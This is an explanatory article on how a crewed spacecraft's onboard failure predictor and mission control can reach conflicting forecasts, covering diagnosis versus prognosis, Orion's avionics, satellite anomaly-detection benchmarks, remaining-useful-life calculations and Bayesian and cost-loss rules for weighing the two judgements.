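# When a spacecraft's onboard AI predicts a failure and the ground disagrees

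## What is the conflict, and who is involved in it?

A crewed spacecraft carries hundreds of sensors that measure temperatures, pressures, voltages and flow rates, and onboard software checks the readings for signs of trouble. The spacecraft also sends readings, called telemetry, to Earth, where flight controllers and engineers check them again. Most of this checking is meant to find existing problems, but some is meant to predict future ones. An onboard predictor is software on the spacecraft that forecasts the failure of a part, whether it uses a physical model, statistics or machine learning.

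The conflict arises when an onboard predictor forecasts that a part will soon fail, but the ground (mission control and its supporting engineers) concludes from the telemetry that the part will last. Somebody then has to decide whether to replace the part, switch it off or leave it running. There appears to be no public case of a learned predictor on a crewed spacecraft contradicting mission control. The evidence comes from simpler alarms, trials of diagnostic software, experiments and aviation, and it only partly applies to learned predictors.

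### Fault, failure and forecast

*Putting Integrated Systems Health Management Capabilities to Work*, by McCann, Spirkovska and Smith, describes a simplified spacecraft life support pump that illustrates the basic terms. The pump draws power through a switching unit called a remote power controller. One sensor measures the current on the line to the pump, another measures the pump's rotation speed, and a third measures the flow of fluid downstream.

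A fault is an abnormal condition in a part, such as a worn bearing in a pump. A failure is the loss of the part's function, as when the pump stops moving fluid. A pump can run for months with a fault before it fails.

Diagnosis is a judgement of what is wrong now. McCann and colleagues show how TEAMS, a commercial diagnostic program, would reach one for the pump by comparing the three readings:

| Current to the pump | Pump speed | Flow | Diagnosis |
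|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | The power controller has failed |
| Normal | Low | Low | The pump has failed |
| Normal | Low | Normal | The speed sensor has failed |

The top row shows a common cause, one fault that explains several abnormal readings at once. In the bottom row, a confirming cue is missing. This is a second, separately measured sign that should be present if the warning is true. A pump that had slowed down would also move less fluid. Since the flow is normal, the speed reading is probably wrong.

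Now suppose all three readings are within their limits, but each week the pump draws slightly more current to move the same amount of fluid. A program or an engineer might infer that a bearing is wearing out and that the pump will stop in about forty days. That is a prognosis, a judgement of what will fail and when, and the forty days are the pump's remaining useful life. Predictive maintenance means using such a forecast to decide when to replace the pump, say on day thirty, instead of replacing it at a fixed interval or after it has stopped.

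Disagreements about diagnosis are usually easier to settle than disagreements about prognosis. If two parties disagree about whether the pump has failed, they can usually find out by taking another measurement. If they disagree about whether it will fail in forty days, further measurements may help, but only waiting can settle the question. A crew that replaces the pump on day thirty will not see what it would have done on day forty, although tests on the old pump may show whether its bearing was worn. A false alarm (a warning of a fault or failure that does not exist or does not occur) can therefore be hard to tell from a correct warning that the crew acted on in time. A miss (a real fault or failure with no warning) is easier to recognise afterwards.

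### Who monitors the spacecraft

The caution and warning system is the simplest of the onboard parties. Each sensor has an upper and a lower limit, and when a reading crosses either, the system sounds a tone, lights a lamp and writes a message to a log. It leaves any repair to the people it alerts. Hornyak, in *Emergency, Caution, and Warning System*, describes its purpose as notifying people in orbit and on the ground of a hazard that requires the crew to act.

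Fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) is onboard software that detects a fault, locates it and carries out a response that engineers prepared before the flight, such as switching to a backup unit. If the response depends on a single measured value crossing a limit, engineers call that limit a redline. An FDIR response can finish before anyone has read the message about it.

The crew can then look behind a panel, listen to a pump or feel whether a pipe is warm, which no software on board can do. In *From Space to Street*, a NASA presentation on autonomy in deep space, Vera (2025) counts astronauts as sensors and as a source of hypotheses about what has gone wrong.

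On Earth, flight controllers do most of the diagnosis. One failure often sets off many alarms, because everything that depends on the failed part begins to give abnormal readings too. McCann and colleagues describe how controllers sort through this cascade to find the "parent" malfunction before the crew starts on a repair procedure. Afterwards the controllers work out which systems have lost their backups and could not survive another failure. Vera lists what they ask along the way:

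- How long is it until the fault, if it is real, does harm (the time to effect)?
- What is the next worst thing that could happen?
- Could one cause explain all the readings?
- Which other signs ought to be there if the warning is true?

Written procedures do not replace this work because, Vera says, they are only "one failure deep". He says Houston's flight control staff has about 70 people across three daily shifts and 22 disciplines, with about 660 years of combined console experience.

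Engineers who know the hardware support the flight controllers. For Artemis II, which took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, these engineers worked in the Orion Mission Evaluation Room. NASA says the room had 24 consoles, usually with two engineers at each, and that more than 300 people supported the mission from there. The engineers came from NASA, Lockheed Martin, the European Space Agency and Airbus. The flight control team sent commands to the spacecraft and relied on them to explain unexpected behaviour. "The ground" is therefore a large group in which the people who command the spacecraft and the people who built it know different things and may disagree at first.

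On a crewed spacecraft, a simple alarm usually alerts the crew to a fault, people on Earth do much of the diagnosis, and the crew does the hands-on work. On the first day of Artemis II, for example, the crew reported a blinking fault light on the toilet. Mission control assessed the data and worked with the crew to restore the toilet to normal operation, according to NASA's *Artemis II Flight Update*.

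### The AE-35 unit

The best-known example of this conflict is fictional. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the 1968 film by Stanley Kubrick and novel by Arthur C. Clarke, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a ship bound for the outer planets. HAL predicts that the AE-35 unit, which keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth, will soon fail. The astronauts bring the unit inside, test it and find nothing wrong. In the film, HAL proposes that they put it back and let it fail. Mission control agrees, but reports that a twin HAL 9000 on Earth has found the ship's computer to be in error. The story is not evidence about real software, but it shows why such a disagreement is hard to settle. A part that passes a test today can still fail in a few days, and if this one does, the ground could lose contact with the ship.

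### Why the question is practical

Equipment problems are normal in human spaceflight. Vera counts 362 anomalies in the Apollo programme. Of these, 35 were significant incidents, or about three per mission. McCann and colleagues note that five of the seven Apollo missions sent to land on the Moon had malfunctions that threatened the mission.

The International Space Station has a longer record. Vera counts 660 Class 2 alarms, about 29 a year, which call for immediate action by the crew or the ground to avoid injury, death or damage to the station. Over roughly the same period, he counts 33 incidents in vehicle systems that required urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. At those rates, there were about seventeen alarms for every such incident. The other alarms were not necessarily false, since a real alarm can have an obvious cause. Still, the ratio suggests that people on the station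 and in Houston spend far more time deciding what an alarm means than dealing with emergencies. All these figures cover anomalies and simple alarms, so they don't show how often a predictor would be right.

So far the ground has nearly always been close enough to help, but on a mission to Mars it would not be. When the two planets are farthest apart, about 400 million kilometres, a radio signal takes about 22 minutes each way, so a question and its answer take about 45. *A System for Fault Management for NASA's Deep Space Habitat* cites delays "as long as 20+ minutes" and warns that the ground could detect a problem too late to help. *Transitioning Autonomous Systems Technology Research to a Flight Software Environment*, by Frank and Aaseng, states more strictly that the spacecraft and its crew must make any decision that cannot wait for a signal to go to Earth and back.

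Such a mission would last about three years. If urgent incidents occurred at the station's rate, the crew would face about five of them (a crude estimate, since a Mars ship would be a different vehicle). Vera adds that nobody could evacuate the crew or resupply them in transit. This makes both false alarms and wrongly dismissed warnings more serious. Replacing a pump because of a false alarm uses up a spare that the crew cannot replace during the trip. If the ground dismisses a correct warning and the pump fails, the crew may lose equipment they cannot do without.

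The delay matters more for some forecasts than for others, though. Engineers on Earth have no time to study the data if the predicted failure is ten minutes away, but they have ample time if it is forty days away, even with Mars at its farthest. Many disagreements between an onboard predictor and the ground would leave enough time for study, and in those cases judging who is right would be a bigger problem than the delay.

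### What crewed spacecraft carry in 2026

Orion, the Artemis spacecraft, is the best case because NASA and the manufacturers have published a fair amount about it. It carries threshold alarms and fault detection, isolation, and recovery (FDIR). NASA's *Crew Systems* describes a caution and warning system that alerts the crew to faults and links to electronic procedures, so the astronauts can call up the urgent steps for each alarm. The alarm can bring up the right procedure but cannot act on the fault itself.

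The flight computers have much more authority. Orion has four flight computer modules, which continually check that their operations match. According to NASA's *Avionics and Software*, a module that differs from the others stops all its outputs, resets itself, takes in the spacecraft's current state from the other modules and rejoins them, all within 22 seconds. It doesn't need approval from the ground. If all four modules fail, a separate computer with independently developed software takes over. The crew can take manual control at any time, and mission control can adjust how the software operates. So Orion's automation has wide authority over prepared responses to present faults, and people can still intervene.

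These descriptions do not include forecasting. *Vehicle Systems Management on Orion* (Garcia-Galan, Chun and Mueller, 2007) lists ten core functions for the spacecraft's management software, including FDIR, caution and warning, and the logic for deciding on an abort, but not prognosis. NASA's current account of the avionics mentions no learned predictor either. One could still exist, but the account is detailed enough to include the Sun sensors, so it would be strange to leave out a predictor with any authority over the spacecraft.

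Diagnostic software of the TEAMS kind has come closer to flight. Frank and Aaseng report a ground demonstration with Orion's first test flight and trials of other diagnostic programs aboard the space station. In an older presentation, from when Orion was still called the "Crew Exploration Vehicle", NASA said that a TEAMS model of Orion would "be certified and flown". NASA's current description of the avionics does not mention it. Frank and Aaseng think flight programmes have had good reasons to hesitate, because the missions did not require the extra autonomy and nobody could confidently estimate its cost or how much processing power and memory it would need.

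The documented uses of machine learning in the Orion programme are on the ground. Lockheed Martin (2021), which builds Orion, announced that it had used software from the Japanese company NEC to analyse the spacecraft's test data. In four hours the software built a model of the vehicle's normal behaviour from what Lockheed Martin called nearly 150,000 sensors, with over 22 billion logical relationships between them. (NEC describes these as 150,000 "points of telemetry data", which is more consistent with the figure of more than 1,200 sensors in Tech Briefs' *Orion Paving Humanity's Path to the Moon*.) Engineers can compare later tests with this model to detect anomalies, but this does not estimate any part's remaining useful life. Lockheed Martin presented use during crewed missions as a future aim, so the announcement does not support the claim that a learned system monitored Artemis II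 from on board.

NASA's Johnson Space Center has also developed an assistant for the flight software engineers in the evaluation room. Wang and Delgado's *The Role of AI in JSC Engineering* describes a set of language models that search flight rules, problem reports and other Orion records to help diagnose faults. The assistant runs on Earth, and the paper does not say whether anyone used it during Artemis II. The paper also lists component failure prediction and estimates of remaining useful life among the centre's "capabilities and interests", but does not say that such a system has flown.

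These documents cover Orion and, more thinly, the space station. They do not settle what SpaceX's Dragon, Russia's Soyuz or China's Shenzhou carry.

In the public record of Artemis II, people did the forecasting. As the crew flew home, mission managers on the ground cancelled a piloting demonstration to make time for an extra test of the propulsion system. They wanted better data on a small leak of helium, the gas that pushes propellant towards the engines, for their prognosis of whether the leak would matter by reentry. Ars Technica's *Orion helium leak no threat to Artemis II reentry* (2026) reported that the leak would not endanger the return but would require a redesign.

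## Why can the spacecraft and the ground reach different forecasts?

Onboard and ground forecasts can differ because they use different methods, data, or assumptions about how a part wears out. Some common warning methods add to the confusion because they don't produce a forecast.

Suppose a motor drew 1.00 ampere thirty days ago and draws 1.45 amperes today. A third of the rise, 0.15 amperes, came in the last three days. Engineers count the motor as failed when it draws 1.60 amperes.

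### Fixed limits

According to Pesola, Kolcio and colleagues in *A Hybrid Model-Based and Data-Driven Framework for Automated Spacecraft Fault Detection*, experts usually set each sensor's upper and lower limits for simple alarms by hand, using data from earlier missions, test results and their own judgement. They often have to adjust these limits as parts age.

Suppose the motor's upper limit is 1.50 amperes, so there is no alarm today. If the current keeps rising as it has in the last three days, the alarm will sound tomorrow, two days before failure. If it rises at the average rate for the month, the alarm will sound in a little over three days, nearly a week before failure. The length of the warning therefore depends on how fast the current rises, which a limit does not measure. Flight controllers whose displays show only limit violations would see nothing wrong with this motor today,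 even while an onboard predictor forecast its failure.

### Model-based diagnosis

Another method starts from a model of how the equipment should behave. In *Modular AI for Faults*, Stottler, Finnigan and colleagues (2025) describe MAIFLOWER, diagnostic software they are developing for a mobile solar array on the Moon. The model contains the components (including the sensors), the connections between them, their normal behaviour and their known faults. The software simulates what each sensor should read under the current commands and compares the result with the real readings. A large gap indicates a fault. The software then searches the model for faults that would produce the same pattern of gaps and lists them.

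A model might predict that the motor will draw 1.02 amperes at today's speed and load. The residual, which is the gap between measured and expected current, is then 0.43 amperes. A worn bearing, a damaged winding or a drifting current sensor could each cause this gap. A worn bearing would probably also make the motor run hotter, so a normal temperature would make a drifting sensor more likely.

The result depends on how accurate and complete the model is. Pesola and colleagues warn that if a model fails to capture some normal behaviour, the software may report a healthy spacecraft as faulty. Stottler and colleagues warn that the software may also miss a fault that the model doesn't include. Somebody also has to decide how large a residual must be before the software treats it as a sign of a fault. Pesola and colleagues let software learn these tolerances instead, and tested the approach on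 a laboratory test bed that turns like a spacecraft. They deliberately injected faults in 15 of the 29 runs, and report that the learned tolerances performed better than those that experts had tuned by hand. The evidence for MAIFLOWER comes from simulated faults.

### Learned models of normal behaviour

Machine learning can replace the hand-built model, but there are few real faults to learn from. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (Goetze, Schlippe and Lakey, 2026) cites a study of seven spacecraft that found fewer than 200 critical anomalies in over a decade. Many detectors therefore learn what normal telemetry looks like and flag anything else. The best detector Goetze and colleagues tested forecasts the next readings from the previous ones and raises an alarm when the real readings differ too much from the forecast.

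*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique for one of its two satellite missions. A neural network compresses a short stretch of telemetry into a few numbers, then rebuilds the original from them. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns less accurately than familiar ones, so a large error suggests an anomaly.

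These detectors can pick up faults that nobody thought to model. But Stottler and colleagues point out that the detectors cannot reliably trace the cause, particularly when it lies in a part without a sensor.

They could also miss slow wear. That network takes in telemetry in stretches of 64 readings taken 30 seconds apart, or 32 minutes. At the month's average rate, the motor's current rises by about 0.0003 amperes in that time. The software also retrains every month on the previous month's data to adapt to gradual change. After retraining, it could treat 1.40 amperes as normal for this motor. An engineer with the full history would still compare today's current with the original 1.00 amperes.

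### False alarms in real telemetry

The main public test of these detectors uses telemetry from European Space Agency (ESA) satellites. Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024), in *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, published years of data in which engineers and machine learning experts had labelled the unusual events. Two missions serve for testing, with 844 labelled events between them. Only 148 of these are anomalies. Nearly all the rest are what the benchmark calls rare nominal events, such as planned manoeuvres, resets and calibrations. (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2024), in *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, offer a second set of labelled data, from a small ESA satellite.)

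Precision is the share of alarms that match a labelled event, and recall is the share of labelled events that set off an alarm. The benchmark also lowers precision when a detector marks long normal periods as unusual, so subtracting precision from 100% gives an upper bound on the share of false alarms. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on the same data and defines precision without this penalty.

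| Detector | Telemetry | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kotowski and colleagues, best method | Mission 1, all channels | 5% | 87% |
| Kotowski and colleagues, best method | Mission 2, all channels | 20% | 97% |
| Kotowski and colleagues, best method | Mission 1, six channels | 99.9% | 42% |
| Goetze and colleagues, version for onboard use | Mission 1, six channels | 99.9% | 62% |
| Nguyen and colleagues, best of five | Mission 1, all channels | 83% | 63% |
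| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 1, all channels | 85% | 41% |
| Alcarria and colleagues | Mission 2, all channels | 72% | 62% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers divided the data differently between training and testing. Kotowski and colleagues also made little attempt to tune their methods, since they wanted a baseline for others to improve on. Still, the 2026 results are much better than that baseline on the full set of channels (a channel is one measured quantity, such as a temperature).

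Kotowski and colleagues found that each additional channel is another chance for a false alarm, and that false alarms spread to related channels. If a spacecraft had 1,000 independent channels and each gave one false alarm in 1,000 days, the crew would get about one a day. The near-perfect precision on six channels is therefore weak evidence of how well prediction would work across a whole crewed spacecraft.

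Even the better detectors raise false alarms and miss events. On Mission 1, up to 15% of the alarms from Alcarria and colleagues' software were false, and it missed 59% of the events. It also marked about 2% of normal readings as unusual, which would amount to roughly eight days over a year of normal operation. On Mission 2, up to 28% of its alarms were false, it missed 38% of the events, and it marked about 20% of normal readings as unusual, or roughly ten weeks over a year.

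Nguyen and colleagues report an even wider range of precision, from less than 1% to 83% for their five detectors on all the Mission 1 channels. Their paper gives identical scores for one detector on two missions, probably by mistake, so its figures warrant some caution.

Operators may face a higher false-alarm rate than these scores suggest. Allegrini and Pompei (2026), in *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry*, explain that ESA's anomaly detection challenge counts detections of rare nominal events as correct. Such events make up 613 of the 644 labelled events in Mission 2. A detector that found all 644 and raised no other alarms would have perfect precision, but only 31 of its alarms would concern real anomalies. Engineers who knew the schedule could immediately dismiss most of the others.

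All these tests concern learned anomaly detectors on uncrewed satellites. None of the detectors estimates when a part will fail, so their scores don't measure how often an onboard failure predictor would raise a false alarm.

### Remaining useful life

Prognosis adds a step that the other methods lack. Daigle and Sankararaman describe it as estimating the present state of the equipment and then projecting that state forward in time. The simplest projection is a straight line:

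remaining useful life = (failure threshold − present value) ÷ rate of change

The onboard predictor uses the rate from the last three days, 0.05 amperes a day, and gets (1.60 − 1.45) ÷ 0.05, or 3 days. The ground uses the rate from the whole month, 0.015 amperes a day, and gets 10 days.

Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about the last three days. Over the first 27 days, the current rose by only about 0.011 amperes a day. If the bearing has recently begun to wear faster, the ground's average includes 27 days that are now of little use for predicting wear, and ten days is too long. If the jump in current is temporary, perhaps because the lubricant was cold, the old rate could return and the motor might last thirteen or fourteen days. If the wear is still accelerating, even three days is too long.

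A real current also fluctuates around its trend. *Modeling dependent degradation data considering inherent causal relationships for reliability analysis* (2026) separates the trend from random variation over time and from measurement error. Without the measurement error, a simple version for the current after t days is:

X(t) = x + bt + σB(t)

Here x is today's current and b is the daily rise. B(t) is a Wiener process, a continuous random walk whose typical distance from zero grows with the square root of time. The number σ sets the size of the fluctuations. The motor fails when X(t) first reaches the threshold L.

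For a model of this kind, *A Joint Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming Approach for the Integrated Predictive Maintenance* (2022), a paper on power systems, gives the remaining life an inverse Gaussian distribution. This is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late failures. Its mean is the straight-line answer, and its standard deviation follows from the same terms:

mean = (L − x) ÷ b

standard deviation = σ√(L − x) ÷ b^1.5

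Suppose σ is 0.02 amperes per square root of a day. The onboard forecast is then 3 days with a standard deviation of 0.7 days, and the ground's is 10 days with a standard deviation of 4.2 days. The ground's forecast has a wider spread because a slower trend leaves more time for the fluctuations to add up. The chance that the current reaches 1.60 amperes within three days is about 55% at the onboard rate and about 0.2% at the ground's rate.

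So both sides can attach error margins to their forecasts and still contradict each other, because these margins cover random variation around a known rate, and the two sides disagree about the rate. The short window also makes the onboard rate less precise. With the same σ, a rate measured over three days has a standard error of about 0.012 amperes a day, compared with 0.004 over thirty days.

Sankararaman and Goebel, in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, divide the uncertainty into four parts, and most of them are easy to see in the motor:

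- The present state may be wrong. If today's reading is 0.03 amperes too high, the onboard forecast should be 4.5 days and the ground's about 13.
- Future use is unknown, and Sankararaman and Goebel consider this the most important source. If the crew halves the motor's running time and wear depends on running time, the forecasts become 6 and 20 days.
- The model may be wrong. The wear may not follow a straight line, and the threshold is itself an estimate. If the motor really fails at 1.75 amperes, both forecasts double.
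- The calculation that combines these uncertainties is usually approximate.

Daigle (2012) also regards random variation and unknown future use as unavoidable. Better software can describe them more accurately but cannot remove them.

This arithmetic also doesn't account for sensor drift. A current sensor whose readings slowly drifted upwards would produce exactly the same curve with no fault in the motor. The motor would still draw 1.00 ampere and might run for years. Both forecasts would then be wrong by far more than the seven days between them.

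### Where the disagreement comes from

The motor example gave both sides the same readings, but the ground often has fewer. Goetze and colleagues note that limited bandwidth often forces a spacecraft to send fewer samples or only some of its measurements, which can hide subtle anomalies. Gaps in transmission remove more data, and processing on the ground can remove more still. Alcarria and colleagues put their data on a regular grid, with one value every 30 seconds for one mission and every 18 seconds for the other, and had to add a step to keep short events from disappearing. Suppose the motor's current jumps for five seconds each time it starts. An onboard predictor could use every jump, while engineers with one reading every 30 seconds would see about one in six.

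The ground's data are also older than the spacecraft's. The delay ranges from seconds in low Earth orbit to hours in deep space, according to Goetze and colleagues, and is longer when no ground station is in view. An hour's delay matters little for the motor, whose current rises by only 0.002 amperes in that time even at the faster rate. But if a fault develops in minutes, the ground may be judging a condition that no longer exists.

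Engineers on Earth have test records and the histories of similar parts. If identical motors have run for months at 1.65 amperes, they have good reason to doubt the failure threshold and any forecast that depends on it. They may also know more about how the motor will be used. A predictor that assumes the motor will keep running as it did this week will be wrong if flight controllers plan to switch it off tomorrow.

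The crew can provide evidence that neither the onboard AI nor the ground has, but it affects neither forecast until they report it. An astronaut who hears the bearing grinding has a reason to believe the higher current reading. Finding the motor cool and quiet would instead be a reason to suspect the sensor.

Different models can produce different forecasts from identical data. *Prognostics for Autonomous Electric-Propulsion Aircraft*, by Schumann, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a NASA system for drones that runs a lightweight battery predictor on board and leaves heavier calculations to a server on the ground. In the paper's battery model, a battery under load can fall to its cut-off voltage and then supply more power after a rest, because charge from its interior replenishes the surface of the electrode. A predictor that only extrapolates the voltage could therefore forecast an empty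 battery too early.

Limited onboard computers also make a difference for learned detectors. Goetze and colleagues cut the working memory that their detector needs from about 2,000 kilobytes to 59 so that it would fit on a small satellite. Its precision stayed the same, but its recall fell from 72% to 62%. If the ground ran the large version and the spacecraft the small one, the ground would catch some events that the spacecraft missed. (Nobody has flown the small version, which the researchers tested only on recorded telemetry.)

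A bad sensor is more misleading when both sides use it, because it can make them agree. If the onboard predictor and the ground use the same drifting current sensor, a matching forecast from Earth does not independently confirm the onboard one. They will disagree only if one of them checks the sensor against something else.

Finally, the fault may be in the computer that runs the predictor. Radiation, for example, could corrupt its memory and make it give a wrong forecast from good data and a sound model. Engineers can check for this by running the same program on the same data on Earth. If the answers differ, the onboard computer may be at fault, provided that the data arrived intact. If they match, the computer is probably working properly, but both copies may still share a design mistake. In *2001*, mission control makes this kind of comparison when it uses the twin HAL 9000 to check the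 one on the ship.

### What the two sides disagree about

"The computer predicts a failure and the ground disagrees" can describe four different disputes. For the motor, they might look like this:

| Question | Onboard predictor | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Does a fault exist? | The motor is wearing out | The motor is healthy and the sensor is drifting |
| What is the fault? | A worn bearing | A damaged winding |
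| When will it matter? | In 3 days | In 10 days |
| What should the crew do? | Replace the motor now | Keep it running and watch the current |

These disputes are partly independent. The two sides can agree that the bearing is worn and will fail in three days, but disagree about whether to use the last spare or switch to a backup. They can also agree on what to do without agreeing on the cause. For example, MAIFLOWER's design calls for putting equipment into a safe state (safing) before diagnosing the cause of a warning.

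However, safing can cause harm. The solar array that Stottler and colleagues want to protect is 20 metres tall and must stay within three degrees of vertical while it unfolds. If a false alarm made the software adjust an array that was already upright, it could make the array unstable.

A dispute about timing may have no practical effect either. If the crew plans to replace the motor tomorrow, it doesn't matter whether it would have lasted three days or ten. The difference matters when the spacecraft needs that same motor for a manoeuvre on day six, because under the shorter forecast it would fail before then.

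It may also be unclear why the ground disagrees. Engineers who say the motor "will last" might mean that it is wearing slowly, or that it is not wearing and the sensor has drifted. More readings from the same sensor could help establish the rate of wear, but they would not reveal drift. Detecting drift requires a separate measurement, such as the motor's temperature or the current at the power supply.

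## How much weight should each judgement get?

The weight of a judgement depends on how often its source is right about this kind of fault. General reputation is a poor guide, since engineers who excel at spotting worn bearings may have no way to detect a damaged winding. Bayes' rule combines each side's error rates with what people knew before the warning.

Suppose the onboard predictor warns that a motor will fail within 72 hours, and the ground replies that the motor is healthy, meaning it will last longer than that. The rates below are invented, because there seem to be no published ones for a failure predictor on a crewed spacecraft. The arithmetic is the same for simple alarms, diagnostic software and learned predictors.

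### From a warning to a probability

The calculation starts from the base rate, which is the share of motors of the same type, age and use that fail within any 72 hours, regardless of any warning. Suppose this is 2%. The predictor warns of 90% of failures and gives false alarms on 5% of healthy motors.

Out of 10,000 such motors, 200 will fail, and the predictor issues warnings for 180 of them. It also issues warnings for 490 of the 9,800 healthy motors. So 180 of the 670 warnings are correct, and a motor with a warning has about a 27% chance of failing. The chance is this low, even though the predictor catches 90% of failures, because there are so many more healthy motors than failing ones.

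Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A 2% chance means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the motor will fail, divided by the probability of seeing it if the motor is healthy. For the warning, this is 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 18 to 49, which is a probability of 18 ÷ (18 + 49), again 27%.

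A likelihood ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The same warning can justify very different conclusions about motors with different base rates. If the motor were old and had a base rate of 10%, the warning would raise its chance of failing to 67%.

### What the ground's verdict adds

The ground's judgement is also evidence, with its own likelihood ratio. *Likelihood ratios*, an article on medical tests, explains that one can multiply the odds by each test's ratio in turn.

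Suppose the engineers judge 20% of the motors that will fail to be healthy, and 90% of those that won't. The likelihood ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or about 0.22. This lowers the odds of failure from 18:49 to 4:49, a chance of about 7.5%. The engineers' verdict offsets most of the AI's warning, but the motor is still nearly four times as likely to fail as it seemed before either judgement.

Now suppose the fault shows only in brief jumps of current, which the ground's thinned-out telemetry mostly misses. The engineers would then say "healthy" for about 85% of failing motors and 90% of healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.85 ÷ 0.90, or 0.94, and the chance of failure stays near 26%. The engineers' verdict now carries almost no weight, even if they use the same words with the same confidence. It would be useful to ask them how often they would call a motor with this fault healthy.

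The predictor's rates can also change with the circumstances. Suppose the warning came during a planned manoeuvre, when the predictor gives false alarms on 30% of healthy motors. The likelihood ratio is then 3 instead of 18, and the warning raises the chance of failure to only about 6%. An engineer who points this out gives a better reason to doubt the warning than one who says the software is often wrong.

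### When to act

The crew needs more than a probability to decide what to do. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson (2014) explain a simple rule from weather forecasting for users such as a governor who may have to evacuate a city. If C is the cost of acting and L is the loss that acting avoids, the user should act when the probability of the event exceeds C ÷ L.

If replacing the motor, including the spare and the crew's time, costs a tenth as much as losing it in service, the crew should replace it when its chance of failing is above 10%. That chance is 7.5% when the ground could have seen the fault, so the crew should leave the motor alone. It rises to 26% when the ground could hardly have seen the fault, and the crew should then replace the motor.

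In the second case, the ground is probably right that the motor will last, with odds of about three to one. The crew should still replace it, because a needless replacement does much less harm than a failure. So when the spacecraft and Earth disagree, the better choice can be to act on the judgement that is less likely to be right.

The choice of policy matters more over many warnings. Suppose a replacement costs 10, a failure costs 100, and a crew or fleet operates for 10,000 72-hour periods. The table compares four policies for a "well-informed" ground team, which calls 20% of failing motors healthy, and a "poorly informed" one, which calls 85% of them healthy.

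| Policy | Replacements | Failures | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | 200 | 20,000 |
| Replace after every warning | 670 | 20 | 8,700 |
| Replace if a well-informed ground agrees with the warning | 193 | 56 | 7,530 |
| Replace if a poorly informed ground agrees with the warning | 76 | 173 | 18,060 |

Giving the ground a veto saves a little money overall but leads to more failures when the ground is well informed. When the ground is poorly informed, a veto loses almost all the benefit of having a predictor. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, a medical review, calls this kind of rule, in which both tests must be positive, "believe the negative".

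Acting on every warning can be worse than never acting. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the condition for warnings to be better on average than never acting. The share of events that draw a warning, divided by the share of non-events that do, must exceed a threshold that rises as events become rarer. With a base rate of 2% and a cost ratio of 1 to 10, the threshold is 5.4, which the predictor's ratio of 18 exceeds. With a base rate of 0.5%, the threshold is 22, so a crew would do better on average to ignore every warning.

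### What the rule assumes

The rule requires a number for the loss. Palmer and Richardson accept that a loss may include human suffering, but they say one has to assume it can have a numerical value. People may reasonably refuse to put a number on a crew member's life. But any choice about the motor implies some ratio between the cost and the loss, and that ratio is easier to question when it is written down.

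The harm of using a spare also changes during a mission. If the crew has three spare motors, using one may be a tenth as bad as the loss. If only one is left and other motors may need it, using it might be a third as bad. The threshold is then 33%, and the crew should keep the motor running even at a 26% chance of failure.

The simple rule also assumes that the replacement works and adds no new fault. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, discuss a medical version without this assumption, in which the threshold rises with the harm that a treatment does and falls with its effectiveness. The same reasoning for the motor gives:

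threshold = (C ÷ L + h) ÷ e

Here e is the share of failures the replacement prevents, and h is the chance that the work causes an equally serious new fault, such as a leak from a connector the crew had to open. If e is 80% and h is 3%, the threshold rises from 10% to about 16%. If e is 50% and h is 5%, it rises to 30%, so the crew should leave the motor alone in both versions of the example. The crew may therefore have good reason to ignore a fairly credible warning when the repair is unreliable.

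A further assumption is that only the average loss matters. That suits a weather service with thousands of forecasts better than a crew with one spacecraft. In Stephenson's example, with 30 daily forecasts of a rare hazard, the average loss is lowest when the system gives false alarms on 8% of safe days. Limiting the largest total losses requires accepting false alarms on 23% of safe days. A crew that could not survive one large loss might likewise act below the 10% threshold, if it has the spares.

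Finally, the rule describes what people should do once the probability crosses the threshold. In *The boy who cried wolf*, Roulston and Smith add a compliance rate, the probability that users act on a warning. If the crew acted on only half of the predictor's warnings, the total cost in the table would rise from 8,700 to 14,350.

### Independent errors

Multiplying the likelihood ratios is correct only if the two judgements are conditionally independent. *A modular approach to integrating multiple data sources into real-time clinical prediction*, a paper on diarrhoea in children, notes this for medical tests. For motors that will fail, the ground must be no more likely to say "failing" when the predictor has warned than when it hasn't, and the same must hold for healthy motors. The two sides may still agree often, but only because both respond to the motor's real condition.

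This condition may not hold when the predictor and the ground use the same sensor. Suppose the ground agrees with the warning. If its errors are independent of the predictor's, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 ÷ 0.10, or 8, and the chance of failure rises from 27% to 75%. But if most of the predictor's false alarms come from a drifting current sensor that the ground also uses, the ground might judge 80% of the healthy motors that drew a false alarm to be failing, the same share as for motors that will fail. Its agreement would then have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance of failure would stay at 27%.

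The remedy is to use the ground's error rates for motors that the onboard predictor has already flagged, which can differ a good deal from its rates for all motors. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that when two tests tend to agree, the second detects more of the cases that the first detected and fewer of those that it missed. A ground check with an excellent overall record could therefore be weakest where the onboard predictor is also weak.

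### The Knight and Leveson experiment

In a technique called N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers once hoped that keeping the teams apart would make the programs fail independently, in which case they should rarely fail together.

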